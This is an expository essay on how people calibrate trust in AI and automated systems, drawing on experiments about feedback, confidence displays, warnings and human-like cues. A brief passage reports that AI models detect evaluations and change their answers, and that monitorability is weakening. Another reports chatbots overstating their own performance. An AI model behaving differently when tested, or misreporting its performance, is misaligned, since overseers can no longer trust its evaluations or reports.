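Some decisions make it impossible to check whether they were right. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give the example of a college that rejects an applicant and so never learns how that student would have done. Suppose admissions software accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants, 30 of whom fail, and rejects 400, of whom 100 would have succeeded. Even if the college follows every student's progress, it sees only 30 mistakes among 600 students, an error rate of 5%. The true rate is 13%, because the software also wrongly rejected 100 applicants. In other cases, such as advice on long-term investments, the outcome is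 visible but comes too late to help.

### How many clean results are enough

Even a principal who catches every error needs a long record to rule out a modest error rate. If a system's error rate is e, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. By convention, a run of correct results rules out an error rate "at 95% confidence" if a system with that rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the run. For ten results, (1 − e)¹⁰ equals 0.05 when e is 0.259, so ten correct results in a row rule out only error rates above about 26%.

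| Clean trials in a row | Highest error rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The principal needs 299 trials without an error to put the error rate below 1%. If one error occurs, the total needed rises to about 470. For error-free runs longer than about 30 trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials closely approximates the upper limit on the error rate.

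These limits are not estimates of the most likely error rate. The accountant began by expecting 70% success and gave that expectation the weight of ten observed results. After ten clean invoices, she should expect 85% success, but she still can't rule out an error rate of 26%. The expected rate matters most when errors do little harm and she only wants to know how much work the program will save, while the upper limit matters more when a few errors would be ruinous.

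Imperfect checking weakens the evidence further. If the accountant catches 30% of errors, ten invoices that look clean to her are compatible with an error rate of 86%, and she needs about 1,000 apparently clean invoices to conclude that the true rate is below 1%. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future work. She learns little more from three hundred nearly identical invoices from one supplier than from a handful.

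### How trust affects the evidence

Trust affects how much evidence a principal collects, and that evidence in turn affects trust. Someone who distrusts a system may stop using it, and then won't see any results that could restore their trust. For example, a new user of the invoice program might expect 70% success but hold that view only as firmly as if he had seen two results. If the first classification is wrong, his expectation falls to 47%. If he abandons any program he expects to be right less than half the time, he will stop using this one. Even if the program is right 90% of the time, one in ten such users would abandon it after the first invoice and never learn that the error was unusual.

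Someone who trusts a system too much keeps using it, so she can still discover her mistake, but she will do so late if she has cut back on checking. Suppose a clean run leads the accountant to examine only one invoice in ten. If the error rate then rises to 10%, she will find her first error after 100 invoices on average, compared with ten if she had examined them all. If she also catches only 30% of the errors in the invoices she examines, the average rises to about 333.

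People who distrust an automated system do not always see less evidence of how it performs. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators checked the automation more often when they distrusted it, and they could watch a controller while the simulated plant ran. Lee also found that certain sequences of checks were associated with poor performance, so how people distribute their checks may matter as well as how many they make. A firm that distrusts a program can put itself in a similar position to the operators by running the program in the background while staff do the work by hand, then comparing the results.

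Researchers call insufficient monitoring of automation that seems to work "complacency". Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the classic experiment on it in 1993. Participants steered, managed fuel and watched engine gauges in a simple flight simulator. An automated system dealt with most gauge malfunctions, and participants had to step in when it missed one. The system handled a constant 87.5% of malfunctions for some participants and a constant 56.25% for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

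Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they monitored well whether or not the automation's reliability varied. People with other work to do are therefore the most at risk of missing failures, including most principals, who usually delegate a task to free themselves for something else.

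The study mainly compares steady with changing reliability, though it is often cited as evidence that people monitor highly reliable systems badly. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection in 2000. A person with several things to watch should look only occasionally at a gauge that rarely fails, and will therefore sometimes miss a failure. To prove complacency, researchers have to show that people looked less often than they should have, as well as that they missed failures.

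### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

When people can't find out whether a system is right, they may judge it by whether it agrees with them. This can work if their own judgement is good and their errors are unrelated to the system's. A user who is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions will agree with a 90%-accurate system on 74% of them and with a 60%-accurate system on 56%, so agreement helps her find the better one. If she is only guessing, she will agree with either system half the time, so agreement doesn't help her choose. If she and the system make the same mistakes, agreement misleads her.

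Lu and Yin designed an experiment around mistakes that people tend to share. They asked 301 people to predict whether speed daters wanted to see their dates again. Each person answered before and after seeing a model's prediction, and never learned the outcome. The researchers chose the first 20 cases because people in a pilot study had felt confident about them and mostly gave the same answer. That answer was wrong in six of the 20 cases.

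Each participant worked with one of three models. All three were right on 14 of the first 20 cases, but they agreed with the popular answer on 20, 14 and 8 of them, respectively. A participant who always gave the popular answer and believed it would think the first model was perfect, because it made the same six errors she did. She would think the third model was wrong on 12 cases, when it was wrong on only six of them and she was wrong on the other six.

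In the last ten cases, which people found difficult, all three models made identical predictions. Participants who had seen the most agreement in the first 20 cases switched to the model's answer moderately more often than those who had seen the least. More agreement also led participants to side with the model more often when it was wrong, and to rate it as more accurate, competent and reliable, although all three models had been right equally often.

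In the picture experiment, by contrast, corrections raised trust more than agreement did, but participants learned the right answer after every trial. Without that information, a correction looks like an error by the system. People may therefore reject systems that are right where they themselves are wrong, even though those systems could help them most.

In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 participants how accurate the model had been on the first 20 cases before they went on to the last ten. Reliance then depended on that accuracy, and earlier agreement no longer had a measurable effect. In a third experiment, confident disagreement reduced reliance if people had mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, but made no difference if they had mostly agreed on cases they felt unsure about.

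### From tasks one can judge to tasks one cannot

Many principals can judge only part of a system's work. A manager who reads French but not Finnish might test a translation program on French documents and then trust it with Finnish ones. This is sensible if the program's accuracy in French is a good guide to its accuracy in Finnish.

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) studied this kind of inference. In the study, 300 people saw pictures of either shapes or animals and judged whether an AI had identified each one correctly. Half of the pictures showed familiar things, such as circles or cats. The others showed shapes invented for the study or obscure animals such as the markhor, a wild goat. The simulated AI was right on 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten,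 and participants received no feedback.

Participants could almost always tell whether the AI was right about a familiar shape (99.7% of the time), but for unfamiliar shapes they did no better than chance (49.8%). They used the AI's answers on familiar shapes to judge its answers on unfamiliar ones. The odds that they accepted the AI's name for an unfamiliar shape were 1.62 times as high if it had just identified a familiar one correctly. For example, a participant who accepted 50% of these names after a mistake would accept 62% after a correct answer. The researchers found the same pattern with animals.

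The size of this effect does not show how much people weigh the latest result, because the AI's mistakes were concentrated in the middle ten trials, so a participant who had just seen one mistake had usually seen several. Some participants did say that the AI's answer on the previous familiar picture affected how much they trusted its next answer, which suggests that the latest result mattered. But judging the AI by its latest result helped them little, since their success rate on unfamiliar pictures was roughly 50%.

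### When one adviser corrects another

People may also see a success without crediting the system responsible for it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* describes an experiment in which 157 people played students choosing courses with a human adviser. For some, the adviser initially overlooked an invalid choice. In two versions, an AI assistant caught the mistake, either when the adviser consulted it or by monitoring the conversation automatically. In another, the adviser worked alone and found the mistake using a rule book. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

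The adviser's mistakes lowered participants' trust in the adviser and their willingness to use that adviser again. Participants rated the adviser lower on expertise, integrity and benevolence, so a failure of competence also damaged relational trust. The AI's corrections did not measurably raise trust in the AI, and it made no clear difference whether the adviser had called on the AI or the AI had stepped in automatically.

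This may be a reasonable response to very little evidence. Each participant saw only one interaction, and one success should barely change the view of someone who already expects the AI to work. The AI was also right whenever it intervened, so participants never saw a failure that might have made its successes stand out. The study could also have missed a small rise in trust, since the comparison had only about a 73% chance of detecting even a medium-sized effect.

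The penalty for the adviser is more worrying for anyone who wants systems to expose their mistakes. Participants rated the adviser lower for a visible error that did no lasting harm. If nobody had noticed the error, the adviser would presumably have kept the higher ratings, and the student would have had an invalid schedule.

### Accepting answers without checking them

People often miss errors even when they could work out the right answer themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In their first experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. For each problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident justification.

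Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. If participants thought the chatbot was wrong only when they rejected its answer, a chatbot that was wrong about half the time would have seemed wrong on about 14% of the problems they brought to it, including some it had answered correctly.

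The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The problems are designed to tempt people into a particular mistake, and the faulty chatbot made the same mistake, so some participants would have given that answer anyway. The experiment did not record what they thought before they consulted the chatbot. Accuracy is a better measure of the damage. It was 45.8% for people working alone and 31.5% for people with access to a chatbot that gave a wrong answer. That 14-point drop includes problems on which participants never opened the chatbot. If availability alone made no difference, the drop was about 27 points on the problems where they did open it.

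Confidence also did not fall measurably among participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot. Those with access to it reported an average confidence of 77.0% in their answers, compared with 65.3% for those who worked alone. People who reported more trust in AI used the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers. This fits the idea that trust reduces checking, but participants reported their trust after working on the problems, so using the chatbot may have affected their ratings.

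The other two experiments varied the working conditions. In one, a 30-second limit made people less accurate overall but barely changed how often they followed wrong advice (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit). In the other, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), so they had become more selective and not just more suspicious.

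Participants with incentives and feedback still accepted more than half of the wrong advice. They also did better on the one problem that each participant solved without the chatbot, with 64.2% accuracy compared with 42.4% for participants without incentives and feedback. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 45.5% and 30.7% respectively. Wrong advice was therefore associated with a loss of 19 points from the unaided level in the first group and 12 points in the second. The difference between these losses is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that incentives and feedback reduced the loss. Shaw and Nave always combined the two, so their results can't show whether the money or the feedback changed participants' behaviour.

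### When the record no longer applies

Even a long and accurate record describes a particular system doing particular work. If the developer updates the accountant's program, her 300 clean trials are evidence about the new version only as far as it resembles the old one. She may also be slow to notice a change. If the update raises the error rate from 1% to 5% and she carefully checks 20 invoices a week, there is a 36% chance that she will see no errors in the first week. Seeing one error would not show that the rate had risen, because the old version had an 18% chance of making at least one error in 20 invoices.

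A change in the work can have the same effect without any change to the program. If the program is right on 98% of domestic invoices and 70% of foreign ones, its overall success rate is 96.6% while foreign invoices make up 5% of the total. If the firm expands abroad and they come to make up half, the rate falls to 84%. *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju) similarly notes that a machine-learning model's accuracy on one dataset is an unreliable guide to its accuracy on cases unlike those in it.

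The accountant can protect herself by keeping separate records for domestic and foreign invoices, but each record will then contain fewer trials. If only 15 of her 300 clean trials were foreign invoices, the error rate on those could still be as high as 18%.

Test results may also be a poor guide to ordinary use, because AI models increasingly detect tests and adjust their answers. OpenAI has acknowledged this of its own models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). More generally, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

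## Telling people how capable a system is

A principal can learn what a system can do from statements about its performance as well as by watching it work. These statements, called capability information, can come from the system's maker, an outside tester or the system itself. There are four main kinds.

| Kind of information | What the accountant might read | What it can improve |
|---|---|---|
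| Overall accuracy | "Right on 84% of invoices" | Calibration |
| Confidence on the present case | "70% sure of this invoice" | Resolution and temporal specificity |
| Known limits | "Less accurate on foreign invoices" | Functional specificity |
| Advice on when to rely | "Check this invoice yourself" | Reliance, even if trust stays the same |

Knowing where a system tends to fail can be much more useful than knowing its overall accuracy when deciding what to check. When half of the accountant's invoices were foreign, her program was right on 84% of the total but only 70% of the foreign ones. In 100 invoices with this mix, she can expect 16 errors, 15 of them on foreign invoices. If she has time to check 50 invoices and knows only the overall figure, she can do no better than pick at random and will find about eight errors. If she knows that the program makes most of its errors on foreign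 invoices, she can check those and find 15.

### Stated and observed accuracy

People pay attention to a model's stated accuracy, but seeing a few of its results can weaken the effect. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) used the speed-dating task that Lu and Yin later adopted. In the first experiment, 1,994 people made predictions with help from a model. Some read nothing about its accuracy, while others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of cases in an earlier test. Everyone saw the same predictions. After 20 cases, participants learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

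Before this feedback, participants told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than those told 60% or 70%, or given no figure. Participants mostly treated 60% like 70%, and 90% like 95%. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switching before the feedback and 1.4% afterwards. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no measurable difference.

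Participants may have given the 20 observed cases too much weight. The stated figures came from a test on 500 speed daters, although participants knew only that the data set was large. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer out of 20 right, so a score of 80% on 20 cases is weak evidence against a stated accuracy of 90%.

In a second experiment, some participants learned that the model had been right on only 11 of the 20 cases. A model with 90% accuracy would do that badly about once in 17,000 attempts, so those told 90% had good reason to think that the figure did not apply to these cases. Among participants who learned the score, the stated accuracy, 60% or 90%, then made no measurable difference. But in a third experiment, where the stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%, they still had an effect after the same low score. People seem to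 discount a stated figure that conflicts with their experience, but not to ignore it entirely.

### Confidence on the case at hand

People can use a confidence score to judge when to rely on a system, which they can't do with an overall reliability figure. In an early experiment, reported in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an automated aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence.

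The pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

Later experiments found that a confidence display can calibrate trust without improving decisions. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) cites a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy with this result. In *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023), people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People working alone were right 72.1% of the time, and the AI 70%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 72.0% of the time. They agreed with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

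Doubting an AI at the right moment helps only if the person can do better. Suppose an AI is right on 60% of the cases where its confidence is low. A user who is right on 50% of those cases will add mistakes by taking over, even though her doubts are justified.

*Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of interface designs for high-stakes decisions, found that displaying the AI's confidence improved people's performance without significantly raising their trust. A good confidence display should raise trust in some answers and lower it in others, so average trust may not change even when performance improves. However, one participant was unsure whether to trust the confidence level itself.

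### When the confidence is wrong

That participant had a point, because a confidence score is useful only if it is itself calibrated. About 80% of the answers a system gives with 80% confidence should be right. Researchers often summarise the gap between confidence and accuracy as the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group answers by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

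Language models differ greatly in how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. According to ActuIA's *GPT more confident on difficult tasks where it makes the most mistakes*, Sudipta Ghosh and Mrityunjoy Panday tested four models over 24,000 trials in a study published in February 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the smallest calibration error, 0.122, and was right 75.4% of the time. Kimi K2 had an error of 0.726 and was right 23.3% of the time. If overconfidence explains all of Kimi K2's error, its average confidence was about 96%, and someone who believed its scores would have expected about four times as many right answers as it gave.

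Even a calibrated score may be useless for choosing what to check. If the accountant's program gave 84% confidence to every invoice in her mixed pile, its confidence would match its accuracy, but she would still have to choose at random. To help her choose, the score also has to be higher on the invoices the program gets right.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied what happens when a useful confidence score suddenly becomes misleading. Participants saw a simulated AI answer 60 invented questions, so they could not know or look up the answers. For each question, they read the AI's answer and confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement and then learned the result.

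On normal questions, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. After ten normal questions, some participants saw five wrong answers in a row, each with at least 70% confidence. The remaining 45 questions were normal.

After the five confidently wrong answers, participants earned about 4.0 cents per question, while people who saw only normal questions earned 5.2 cents. Another group instead saw five right answers given with 10% to 40% confidence. Their bets fell less, but they still earned only 4.2 cents per question, so answers given with too little confidence can also reduce earnings.

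The researchers also varied the number of confidently wrong answers. The table shows how participants behaved on the last 20 questions, well after the misleading answers had ended.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% |

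One misleading answer did not clearly reduce bets, but three or more did. By the end, people who had seen five could again use the confidence score to judge the AI's answers almost as well as people who had seen none, but they still bet 22% less.

Some of this caution was reasonable. On normal questions, every answer with a confidence above 55% was right, and the five errors showed that this pattern could break. There was less reason for caution after dozens more normal answers. The bets also measure more than trust. If wins and losses are equal in size, someone who is right 90% of the time would earn the most by betting the full ten cents, but even people who saw no misleading answers bet less than that. The session took under seven minutes on average, so it can't show how long distrust would last in daily use.

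### Confidence that people infer from speed and wording

People also form impressions of a system's confidence when it displays no score. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), 113 people watched a person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. The researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way, so the robot and the person performed equally well, but participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46. Faster choices seemed more confident, and speed affected ratings of the robot more than those of the person.

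In another of the seven experiments, participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54% right. Both algorithms then got 65% right, but participants no longer learned which choices were right. They still saw the algorithm with the better earlier record as more confident. Someone who treats this impression as new evidence of accuracy is therefore counting the same record twice.

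These experiments used robots and simple algorithms, so their results may not carry over fully to chatbots. If they do, fast replies could mislead people, because a chatbot's speed depends partly on the length of its answer and how busy its servers are. A language model that takes longer on a hard question might seem less confident, even though the extra work made its answer more reliable.

A chatbot's wording can also make it seem more certain than it should be. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (2025) reports a study of several chatbots over two years of updates. When asked to judge their performance after a task, the chatbots tended to become more overconfident, even when they had done badly. Danny Oppenheimer, a researcher there, warned that confident assertions can make users less sceptical of suspicious answers.

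In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people followed about four in five of a chatbot's wrong answers. This is consistent with the warning but does not test it, because the chatbot justified right and wrong answers with equal confidence, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of wording. A direct test would give people the same answers in confident and hesitant versions and compare how often they followed the right and wrong answers in each version. Hesitant wording would help people spot errors only if the model used it more often when it was wrong. If it hedged every answer, people might trust all its answers less without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

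### Warnings about limits

A warning about a system's limits can prepare people for a failure. In a driving-simulator experiment with 47 people, researchers told some drivers that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could interfere with the car's sensors and trigger an emergency stop. These drivers also experienced a malfunction during practice.

When the car malfunctioned in the main test, average trust among drivers without the warning fell from 5.60 to 5.13 on a seven-point scale, then rose to 5.55. Among drivers with the warning, it barely changed, from 5.75 to 5.67. The warning did not measurably reduce trust before the malfunction, although a common worry is that disclosing a system's limits will do so.

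However, only 11 or 12 people in each group experienced the malfunction, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice. Steady trust would be appropriate if the drivers had already allowed for such failures, but the experiment did not compare their trust with the car's actual reliability, so we don't know whether it was calibrated.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, the 2026 study of a skin-cancer system, did make such a comparison, and its results are less encouraging. It gave each of 418 people in the UK one of five introductions to the system. One had no examples, while three had examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The fifth had both and also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a mole could greatly change the prediction.

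This demonstration had small and inconsistent effects. Compared with the introduction without examples, it changed people's ratings of individual predictions but did not clearly change their overall trust in the system once the analysis adjusted for pre-existing differences. Examples of confident predictions had the same effect as examples of unconfident ones.

The particular cases that people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust ratings were, while the introductions added only about 3%. This does not show that people learned a lot from experience, because the researchers mostly measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the system's performance on the cases they had seen. If one person saw good predictions and another saw bad ones, and both gave the same ratings, their calibration scores would differ even if neither had noticed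 how good the predictions were. The cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves. Participants also never learned which predictions were right, so it is unsurprising that their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

The warning about white trucks is also easier to apply, because a driver can see a white truck ahead, while someone looking at a photograph of a mole cannot tell whether a slight rotation would change the prediction. A warning can improve specificity only if people can recognise the situations it describes.

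### Cues that appear only when they should help

Instead of giving everyone the same information all the time, a system can try to work out when someone needs it. Ma and colleagues built a system that estimates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right on a particular case. It works as follows:

1. A person predicts the incomes of a small sample of people.
2. The system infers simple rules that would produce those predictions, and the person corrects the rules.
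3. The system applies the rules to similar past cases with known answers. The share that the rules get right, with closer matches counting for more, becomes the estimate of the person's chance of being right.
4. The system compares this estimate with the AI's confidence.

The researchers tried three ways of using the comparison. Displaying both estimates gave 75.8% accuracy. On cases where people were more likely than the AI to be right, asking them to decide before they saw its advice gave 76.7%, and hiding its answer gave 75.4%. All three figures were higher than the 72.0% for the plain confidence display, but only the gain from asking people to decide first was clearly larger than chance would explain. Hiding the AI's answer also kept some good advice from people.

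People's reported trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the designs, so the method seems to have improved reliance without changing people's general attitude to it. The method requires past cases with known answers, which many principals lack.

In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) tried to predict when a confidence score would change someone's behaviour. Their participants typed the characters in distorted images or left the job to an AI. For each image, a model used the person's earlier choices to predict how likely they were to hand it over, with and without seeing the AI's confidence score. The system displayed the score when the model predicted that doing so would bring that likelihood sufficiently closer to the AI's chance of success.

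Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of reading an image correctly. If the person has a 60% chance of handing the image over without the score and an 85% chance with it, the score would narrow the gap between the person's figure and the AI's from 30 points to 5, so it is worth showing. If the person would probably hand over the image anyway, the system can leave the score out.

People's choices got worse as the system displayed fewer scores if it picked them at random, but the number had little effect if the system chose which scores to display. The second result comes from only 52 people, and the researchers compared them with people from an earlier round of data collection, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

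The target is also questionable. If an AI has a 70% chance of succeeding at a task and the person has a 50% chance, she should hand over every such task, not just 70% of them. A better target would account for the person's own chance of success, as Ma and colleagues did.

Henrique and Santos use a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options, sees how well its choice turned out and learns which option works best in which circumstances. For their trust indicator, the parts are:

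- **Inputs:** the features of the case, the opinions of the person and the AI where available, and the decision they have provisionally reached.
- **Reward:** a score for the outcome, such as one point for a right answer.
- **Output:** an estimate of the best answer. The indicator marks an opinion as one to trust if it matches this estimate, and as one to distrust if it does not.

One measure of miscalibration is the reward the team lost by not always following the best opinion. If 100 decisions could have earned 100 points and the team earned 64, the distance from perfect calibration is 36. This is easy to calculate afterwards, but it counts every wrong decision as misplaced trust, including those where the person and the AI were both wrong and nobody could have known better.

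The researchers tested the indicator on recorded decisions from three earlier studies and reported that it increased rewards by 10% to 38%. Nobody saw the indicator while making those decisions, so the test measured how good its answers were but not whether people would have followed them.

Even the quality of the answers is hard to judge from these data. On speed-dating decisions from Lu and Yin's first experiment, the best version was right 94% to 96% of the time, compared with 70% for the AI and about 64% for people who used it. But the 9,030 decisions came from 301 people who each judged 30 cases, so the same cases recurred and the algorithm could have learned their answers. A fairer test would use new cases. Which of the three algorithms was best also varied between data sets, and one was right on only 40% of the speed-dating decisions, so a user would need to know in advance which to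 choose.

Henrique (2026), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration*, then tested the indicator in a live experiment with 500 participants and found that it significantly improved performance. This answers the objection that people might ignore it. But the indicator works by estimating the right answer, so it is in effect another adviser, and people have to decide how far to trust it too. To show that it calibrates trust, researchers would have to compare showing people the indicator with simply giving them its answer.

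### Does more information improve calibration?

Information about a system may not make people's trust more accurate if it is always on display, because they may ignore it. Fukuchi and Yamada cite research by Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada in which people kept relying too much on a system despite a constant reliability indicator, but changed their behaviour after an additional signal. Constant displays can still work, as they did for McGuirl and Sarter's pilots, perhaps because the display concerned a danger the pilots were already trying to manage. Occasional signals also carry a risk, since people may take the absence of a signal to mean that all is well.

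People may also struggle to use the numbers. *Misplaced Trust* (2020), a study of people with different levels of mathematical and technical knowledge, noted that no experiments had yet shown conclusively whether information about a model's performance is useful, or to whom. People may often miss small differences in accuracy, as did the participants who treated 60% much like 70%.

Skill at the task may matter as well as skill with numbers. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment on national security decisions in which participants received advice from an AI with either a high-confidence or a low-confidence description. Participants who had done best in practice changed their answers about 20% of the time when the description was high-confidence and 16% of the time when it was low-confidence. Those who had done worst in practice responded about equally to both.

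A simpler or less exact message can sometimes help more than a precise one. In a pilot study, Fukuchi and Yamada found that the AI's raw confidence guided people better than a more direct estimate of its chance of success, possibly because most of those estimates were close to 0% or 100%. Plain advice, such as "check this one yourself", avoids numbers, but people have to trust whoever wrote it.

The most serious problem is that people need to know their own accuracy as well as the AI's. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time on a certain kind of case, and a user is right 65% of the time but believes she is right 85% of the time. Even if she knows the AI's accuracy exactly, she will overrule it when they disagree, and she will get ten fewer cases right in every 100 than if she had followed it.

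Using AI can make this problem worse. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, describes research in which people with AI did better on logic tests than people without it, but consistently overestimated their scores. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment in which willingness to admit ignorance was 44% among people without AI and 3% among those who received wrong AI advice. Financial incentives raised the 3% figure only to 8%.

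*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's displayed confidence, and that the effect continued when they went back to working alone. A confidence score meant to help people compare themselves with the AI can therefore distort how they judge their own ability.

Immediate feedback on results weakened this effect and may be a remedy for it. Yin and colleagues found signs that people who learned both their own score and the model's generally raised their trust in the model when it had done better than they had. The accountant could classify a sample of old invoices with known answers, run the program on the same sample, and compare the two scores separately for domestic and foreign invoices.

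## Signals about intentions and the relationship

Suppose the accountant compares two programs that have each classified 950 of the last 1,000 invoices correctly and made the same kinds of mistakes. The first prints only a category. The second uses polite messages, saves her preferences for filing unusual purchases, and flags the invoices it classified with low confidence. She will probably like the second program more, and may also trust it more, even though their error records are the same.

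Courtesy is a relational signal. It suggests regard for the user, but if 95% of a program's answers have been right, its courtesy gives her no reason to expect better. The program may also save her time by remembering her preferences, which is a good reason to choose it. But if filing a purchase correctly includes filing it her way, the error record already reflects that benefit and she shouldn't count it again.

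The second program's marked doubts can also be evidence of its capability, provided they fall on errors more often than random marks would. Suppose it marks 100 of the 1,000 invoices, and 40 of its 50 errors are among them. Only 10 of the 900 unmarked invoices are wrong, so she can expect about 99% of them to be right, compared with 95% of the first program's invoices. If she checks the 100 marked invoices carefully, she will find 40 errors, whereas a random 100 from the first program would contain about five.

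Error records also don't show whether the program's maker would tell her about a fault she had missed, or what the maker does with her clients' data. Signals about intentions could help her answer those questions, but only if they are evidence of what the maker intends.

### Goodwill as a cushion

de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, set out a theory of how such signals accumulate. Its central idea is relationship equity, an emotional resource that predicts how much goodwill exists between two parties. They compare it to a bank balance, to which good interactions add and from which bad ones subtract. The balance affects how people interpret later events. If it is high, a failure may barely disturb the relationship, and if it is negative, even a small failure may do serious damage.

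The theory draws on research on couples, in which psychologists kept a running total of positive minus negative expressions during a conversation. De Visser and colleagues suggest measuring relationship equity as the area under the graph of this total. Suppose a person has eight good interactions with a system and two bad ones, each worth one point. If the bad ones come last, the running totals add up to 49. If they come first, the running totals add up to 17, although the final total is 6 in both cases. Early failures therefore do more harm than late ones in this theory, whereas order makes no difference in the Bayesian formula.

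The theory also predicts that people with little goodwill towards a teammate will insist on formal rules about who checks what, and will relax them as goodwill grows. This is sensible if the goodwill comes from good work, because a single failure should matter less after a long good record. But relationship equity combines good work and pleasant behaviour in one total. If most of that total came from courtesy, people could relax their checks on a program whose performance did not justify it.

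So far this is a theory without a direct test, and its authors deliberately left open how to measure trust. One difficulty for a test is that goodwill may not stay with the system that earned it. In *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust*, people trusted an agent more if it told them that it had helped them than if it gave no help, but they did not see agents of different colours as distinct individuals. (The help and the announcement came together, so either could have raised trust.)

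Distrust can spread in the same way. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which people supervised four drones. When people knew one drone was faulty, they also trusted the other three less, although those made no mistakes.

### Human-like faces and voices

Some of the evidence that relational signals slow the loss of trust comes from experiments on anthropomorphism, which means giving a machine human features. In three experiments reported in *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016), people took advice from a computer, an animated character or a person, and the advice got worse over time. People lost trust in the more human-like advisers more slowly. That would be useful if the failures were a brief lapse, but when a system has really become less reliable, people overtrust it for longer.

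*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, a replication, found that trust declined differently for different advisers as their accuracy fell, but found little evidence that human features protected it. In the study, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. They guessed alone, saw the recommendation, rated their trust and then made a final choice. The advisers' accuracy fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, then zero.

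Human-like features may also affect people's reported trust more than their behavior. *More Human-Likeness, More Trust?* (2019) describes a cooperative task in which participants gave higher trust ratings to more human-like partners, but only the quality of the advice affected whether they took it. The effect of human-likeness may depend on social role too. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 participants played an air-traffic game and were more willing to accept recommendations from human-like agents with a junior military rank.

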